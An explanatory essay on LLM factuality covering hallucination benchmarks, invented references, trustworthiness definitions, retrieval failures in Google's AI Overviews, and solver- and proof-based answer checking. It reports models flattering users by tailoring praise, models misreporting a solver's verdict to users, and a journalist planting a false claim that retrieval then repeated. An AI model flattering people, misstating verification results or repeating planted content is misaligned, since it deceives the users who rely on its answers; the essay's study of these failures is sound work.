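AA-Omniscience is a stricter test, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, like the penalized score above. When Artificial Analysis launched it in November 2025, the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, at 26% or 28% (the launch article gives both figures). The rates of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5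 Pro were more than three times as high.

A year later, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with a score of 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026). Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so comparing scores directly with those from 2025 probably understates the improvement.

The leading models still resemble A and B. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, which makes its hallucination rate about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 11%, and its score implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. It had the highest net score despite fewer correct answers because it guessed less. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but it was not among the top three, so it must have answered fewer than half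 of the questions correctly.

Kalai and colleagues doubt that separate hallucination tests can do much while the main tests reward guessing. Google's drop from a rate of over 75% to 11% or less shows that a developer can train its models to abstain before the main tests change, though Google may have had reasons other than those separate tests for doing so.

### Invented references and flattery

Question sets like these cover short facts. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) covers a wider range of documented weaknesses. The two Stanford researchers repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They then fitted a trend line to estimate how much of each original effect remained in the newest models, and called a finding expired if a fifth or less remained.

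By this measure, 22 of the 50 findings had expired and 17 had weakened. Eight persisted and three had grown stronger. An expired finding can still hold for individual models, because the verdict depends on the overall trend.

One outdated finding is that language models often invent references. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou gave the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, though some models still do. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets these results as showing that the best models invent references at a rate at or near zero. Hallucinations in niche domains, by contrast, had only become less common. This is roughly what one would expect from the distinction between poorly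 stored facts and rarely seen facts, although Queen and Zou did not set out to test it.

Fake references still appear in the scientific literature, however. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 alone were hallucinated. The two results are compatible because Yin's figure reflects whatever models researchers used in 2025, including older and weaker ones, and even a low rate of invention adds up over millions of papers. Yin also found that preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of the fakes, which means many will stay in the record for later readers and models to pick up.

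A model is sycophantic if it tells users what they want to hear. Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception had expired, including the finding that models tend to abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But models had become more likely to adjust their praise to a user's stated preference. For example, a model may rate a poem more highly if the user says they love it.

Such praise can be free of false statements. "This is a moving poem" is hard to call an error, so a flattering model could do very well on every factuality test described above. Readers would still have good reason not to rely on its opinion.

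### Trustworthiness

Kautz's broader term, trustworthiness, is supposed to cover problems like this. It adds understandability, robustness and human values to factuality. He calls a system understandable if people can follow how it reaches its output, for instance because it uses a simple statistical model. He describes robustness as stability under small changes in the training data, whereas the term commonly also covers changes in the input, such as an irrelevant detail in an economics question. He leaves human values to other chapters, so he does not discuss flattery.

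The definition of trustworthiness lists four properties but doesn't say how much of each a system needs or what to do when they conflict, so it is understandable that 59% of respondents agreed the term is ill-defined. For example, replacing a language model with a simple model that people can understand, which 61% of respondents rated as important, might make a system easier to follow but less accurate.

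Some respondents said that trustworthiness depends on context, and the penalty L for a wrong answer makes that point precise for factuality. On the test of 100 questions, model A earns 60 − 30L points and model B earns 45 − 5L. A scores higher if L is below 0.6 and B scores higher if L is above 0.6, so neither is more trustworthy in general. A suits someone who wants ideas for what an unfamiliar acronym might mean, while B suits someone who needs the load limit of an elevator.

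The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has an established, more detailed definition. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. A system should be valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient; accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable; privacy-enhanced; and fair, with harmful bias managed. Factuality would fall under the first, which NIST treats as the basis for the others. NIST names particular values, such as privacy and fairness, that an auditor can examine separately, while KautzDescribes human values more generally.

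NIST does not set thresholds either. It says the right balance depends on the context of use and that the characteristics can conflict, for example when techniques that protect privacy make a system less accurate. The 59% could therefore make much the same complaint about NIST's definition. But an organization that uses the definition has to write down which characteristics matter for a particular system and how it will measure them, so outsiders can check whether the system meets those standards.

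## Remedies that check the answer

Kautz lists several ways to make language models more factual. Developers can train a model further on documents from one field or on feedback from thousands of human raters. They can also have it read relevant documents before it answers, give it tools such as calculators and citation indexes, or test its output against written rules.

In the AAAI survey, 70% of respondents rated external fact-checking tools important or very important for factuality, second only to new neural network architectures at 73%. A better architecture might produce fewer errors, but users still couldn't tell whether a particular answer was wrong. A tool outside the model can sometimes catch the error.

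### Retrieval-augmented generation

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program finds documents that seem relevant to the question, and the system adds their text to the model's input with an instruction to answer from it. The model can then take the date a museum opened, for example, from a page instead of from its training. But the page may be wrong, and Kautz warns that a system that searches the whole web can pick up errors and even satire.

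Google ran into this problem after it launched AI Overviews in 2024. These are answers that a language model writes from search results, shown at the top of the results page. When people searched for how many rocks they should eat, the overview drew on a satirical article that a geology software company had republished. Google's post about the episode, *AI Overviews*, says that hardly any web pages discuss the question seriously. It also says that overviews generally don't "hallucinate", because Google built them to show only what top search results support. The rocks answer fits that description, since it matched its source. Google then limited the use of satire and humor in overviews.

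Oumi, an AI startup, later tested Google's AI overviews for the New York Times with the SimpleQA questions. According to The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a reprint of the Times article, the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026. Google had upgraded the model from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3 between the two tests. In Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave wrong information 28% of the time without search. If Oumi's and Google's tests are comparable, search removed about two thirds of the errors.

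Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong reference answers, that Oumi used one AI system to grade another, and that the questions don't resemble real searches. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 3% of the reference answers are wrong, which would account for at most a third of the 9% of responses that Oumi marked as errors. The AI grader is a smaller worry for accuracy, since comparing a short answer with a reference is fairly easy.

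The objection about real searches is stronger. SimpleQA is deliberately hard, so overviews probably do better on ordinary searches. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, called this objection "somewhat valid" in an interview with Ortiz for *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*. It also undermines the Times's estimate of tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. Google handles over 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an overview and is as hard as a SimpleQA question.

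Oumi also checked whether the cited pages supported the overviews. Among correct answers, the share with some unsupported content rose from 37% to 56% between the two tests. In February, only 39% of all overviews were both correct and fully supported. This standard is demanding, because an overview fails it with one unsupported extra detail. Oumi compared each overview only with the passages its links pointed to, although Gemini may have read more of the page.

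Oumi found that the sources did not support about a third of individual claims. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), an independent study from March and April, found a much lower share, 11.0% of 98,020 claims. The rate therefore depends heavily on the searches and on how strictly one judges support, but both studies contradict the idea that overviews show only what their sources say. In one case, Google linked to the Classical Music Hall of Fame's list of members, which included Yo-Yo Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

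Retrieval also lets outsiders plant false answers. The journalist Thomas Germain published a blog post claiming he had won a hot-dog-eating championship that didn't exist. A day later, Google's answer ranked him first among tech journalists who eat hot dogs competitively.

### Longer answers with citations

Short questions with a single answer are the easiest case for retrieval. With web search, GPT-5 in its reasoning mode answers about 95% of SimpleQA questions correctly. Fan and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they wrote 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After each opening question, a second language model asks two follow-up questions, and the model being tested must cite a source for its factual claims.

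Outside programming, an automated judge looks up each source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. A claim counts as a hallucination if either check fails. This is stricter than Kautz's definition of factuality, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts as a hallucination. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions, and a single one fails the whole response.

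| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) | GPT-5.2 (reasoning) with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, all four fields | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |
| Research questions: bad reference | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Research questions: unsupported content | 83.9% | 29.5% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search fixed most of the bad references, but even with search, GPT-5.2 about half the time attributed content to research papers that didn't contain it. Fan and colleagues point out that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from their search results. The models may have cited papers after seeing little more than a summary. If so, better access to the text should help a good deal. Search didn't help everywhere, and Claude's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%.

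The automated judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of its decisions about content, so small differences mean little. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones probably do better. Errors tended to accumulate over a conversation, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later, presumably because a model treats its own earlier text as evidence.

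### Checking an answer against rules

A company's written policy can be a better thing to check against than the web. Suppose employees with at least 12 months of service get 25 days of leave a year, and everyone else gets 15. In logic, the policy is:

- Rule 1: if months ≥ 12, then days = 25
- Rule 2: if months < 12, then days = 15

Dana has worked there for 8 months, and a chatbot tells her that she therefore gets 20 days. A language model translates this answer into the same terms:

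- Premise: months = 8
- Claim: days = 20

The solver looks for values that make all four lines true. With months at 8, rule 2 forces days to be 15, so days can't also be 20. The solver reports a contradiction, and the company can block the answer.

An answer can fit the rules without following from them, so to approve an answer, the solver must show that its opposite can't be true. If the chatbot had said 15 days, the solver would add the opposite, "days is not 15", and look for values that fit. There are none, so Dana must get 15. If the chatbot had said 25 days without mentioning how long Dana had worked there, the solver would find that the claim could be true or false, depending on that number.

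The translation into logic can go wrong. If the language model writes "months > 12" in rule 1 and "months ≤ 12" in rule 2, the solver will approve 15 days for someone with exactly 12 months of service, who should get 25. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (Singh, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to detect such errors on 950 translations by language models. In 260 cases (27%), the translation wasn't logically equivalent to a reference translation, but the solver gave the same verdict for both. That rate may not be typical of other tasks, but it shows why a plausible verdict is poor evidence that the translation is right.

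Sometimes there is no single right translation. "Twelve months of service", for example, may or may not include unpaid leave. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) warns that a model may choose one reading without flagging the ambiguity, so the system it describes screens each requirement for ambiguity before translating it.

Rules can also be missing. If a separate document halves the leave of part-time staff and nobody has entered that rule, the solver will prove that a part-timer gets 25 days. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for verifying software, warns of the same "false assurance" from incomplete specifications.

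A language model can misreport a correct result to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) holds the translation and the solver's work fixed and finds that the model's retelling is vulnerable too. For example, Dana's chatbot could receive "this may be true or false" from the solver and tell her that her leave is confirmed.

### Amazon's 99 percent

Kautz cites a 2018 paper for rule checks on model output, but its title shows that it is about access policies at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business. These policies, which determine who may read or change which data, are already written in a formal language, so the paper offers little evidence about translating ordinary prose into logic.

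Kautz's other example, AWS's "automated reasoning checks", does apply to language models. In *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)* (2024), AWS promised "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate. AWS made the service generally available in August 2025 and announced it in *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), which doesn't explain how AWS measured the 99%. A shorter notice, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses". AWS still advertised "up to 99% accuracy" in June 2026, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

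The likely basis is research by Amazon's own staff. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported "soundness" above 99%, and another version with the same title, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives detailed counts. In this system, a language model turns a policy into rules, which the customer's experts can inspect and test. Three language models then translate each answer, and a solver compares the translations. By default, the system gives a verdict only if all three agree.

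In one example, a solver caught a chatbot's error that Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both missed. The chatbot told a senior with $35.40 that this wasn't enough to visit a park in the low season. The visit costs $35.75 with the ordinary senior discount, but the park also sells credits at a reduced price. The solver found that using these credits lowers the total to about $35.34, even though it shrinks the discount.

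On a larger test, An and colleagues compared the checks with language models that judged the same statements directly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning was one of them:

| | Amazon's checks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Valid statements approved | 169 of 1,131 | 622 of 1,131 |
| Other statements wrongly approved | 10 of 558 | 49 of 558 |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Accuracy | 42.4% | 67.0% |
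| Approvals that were right | 94.4% | 92.7% |

An and colleagues use "soundness" in a looser sense than logicians do:

soundness = 1 − (wrong approvals / all decisions)

A program that rejected every statement would score 100% on this measure. Amazon's checks approved few statements, so their 10 wrong approvals were only 0.6% of all 1,689 decisions, but about one in 18 approvals was wrong. If the advertised 99% is this soundness figure, calling it "accuracy at detecting correct responses" is misleading, because the checks detected only 15% of the correct statements.

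However, the checks were about five times less likely than Claude to approve an invalid statement. An airline that wants to avoid promising refunds it doesn't owe might accept the many needless rejections, especially if an employee handles those cases. Many of these rejections come from requiring three matching translations. With a single translation, the system approved 317 valid statements instead of 169, but it also approved 27 invalid ones instead of 10.

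In June 2026, AWS added two ways to repair policies, according to *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). The first works out which changes would make a policy pass the customer's tests, so it can fix the rule for part-timers only if someone has written a test about them. The second refines the descriptions of variables so that fewer translations are ambiguous, which might reduce needless rejections.

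### Planners and proof checkers

Amazon's service is a neurosymbolic system, which combines a neural network with symbolic AI. Such systems can also produce answers, not just check them. Kautz cites a 2023 paper by Guan, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and Kambhampati in which a language model helps build a description of a planning problem, including what each action requires and what it changes. A conventional planner then searches for a plan, and any plan it finds is correct if the description is correct. If the model omits the fact that a robot needs a free hand to pick up a cup, the planner can return a plan that matches the description but that the robot can't carry out.

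This division of labor made the most sense when language models were poor planners. Now that the best models rival conventional planners, they can also propose the plan, and the symbolic program only has to check it.

Mathematicians can use the same arrangement with Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A language model proposes a proof, and Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts it only if every step follows. Nobody has to trust the model or read the proof. *Position* (2026), a paper in favor of such symbolic checks, cites a system from 2025 that proved 95.08% of the problems in miniF2F, a collection of competition mathematics. The system failed to find a proof for the other 5%, but the kernel didn't accept a false one.

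Somebody still has to read the formal statement and check that it means what was intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that an account can never be overdrawn, and defines the balance as deposits minus withdrawals, using natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so it will accept a correct proof that the balance is never below zero even if customers can withdraw more than they deposited.

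The risk is lower for a famous theorem, because many experts can check whether its short formal statement and definitions match what they mean by the theorem. Software specifications are longer and often have only a few readers. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* cites a test in which models often wrote correct code but gave a specification that didn't match the task.

Researchers have tried to automate this comparison. One method has a model translate the formal version back into ordinary language and checks whether the meaning is the same. Singh and colleagues measured how often such methods rank a faithful translation above an unfaithful one, where guessing would score 0.5. Translating back scored 0.578, while a language model they trained for the task scored 0.950. The trained model is useful for finding suspicious translations, but relying on it replaces the guarantee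 with another model's judgment, a point *Position* makes about learned checkers in general. *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026) still describes checking the meaning of a translation as "an open challenge".

### Half symbolic

Respondents to the AAAI survey favored such combinations, and 76.9% rated the integration of learning and reasoning as very important. At least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning are symbolic, according to 61.8% of respondents, including 24.8% who put the share at 75% or more. The other 38.2% put it at 25% or less.

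It is unclear what these percentages measure. If a language model finds a proof and Lean checks it, the symbolic share is close to zero when measured by computation, since the neural network does nearly all of it, but 100% when measured by the proof steps a symbolic program has checked. Two respondents could therefore agree completely on how to build such a system and still answer 5% and 95%.

The question is also about human-level reasoning, which people manage without a proof checker. The chairs of the reasoning chapter note that successful formal methods already reason at "decidedly superhuman levels". The best argument for symbolic techniques is therefore that they provide guarantees, and this holds whether or not a purely neural system could match a person.

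The 76.9% figure is easier to interpret but very broad. The chairs cite DeepSeek-R1, which needs no solver to answer a question, as an example of work that combines reasoning and learning. Someone could therefore rate integration as very important whether they wanted more models like DeepSeek-R1 or a solver behind every answer. It would have been more informative to ask for which uses a sound program should check an AI system's output before anyone acts on it.

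### Facts without a specification

A rule check suits Dana's question because the company's policy determines how much leave she gets. Similarly, a mathematical statement either follows from its axioms and definitions or doesn't. Most everyday claims aren't settled by a fixed set of rules. Some depend on judgment, and HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build verifiable explainability into financial services workflows with automated reasoning checks* (2025) acknowledges that automated reasoning doesn't suit subjective decisions.

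Plain facts are also hard to check with a solver, even when they are easy to write in logic. In Oumi's test, Google's overview gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum. A solver could easily handle "opening year = 1987", but no set of rules implies the right year. One could compare the claim with a database, but someone has to decide what goes into it, and the Wikipedia page that Google cited gave both 1986 and 1987. The museum opened on May 11, 1986. The best evidence is a report in Jamaica's Daily Gleaner from the following day, and preferring it to a travel blog requires plausible reasoning.
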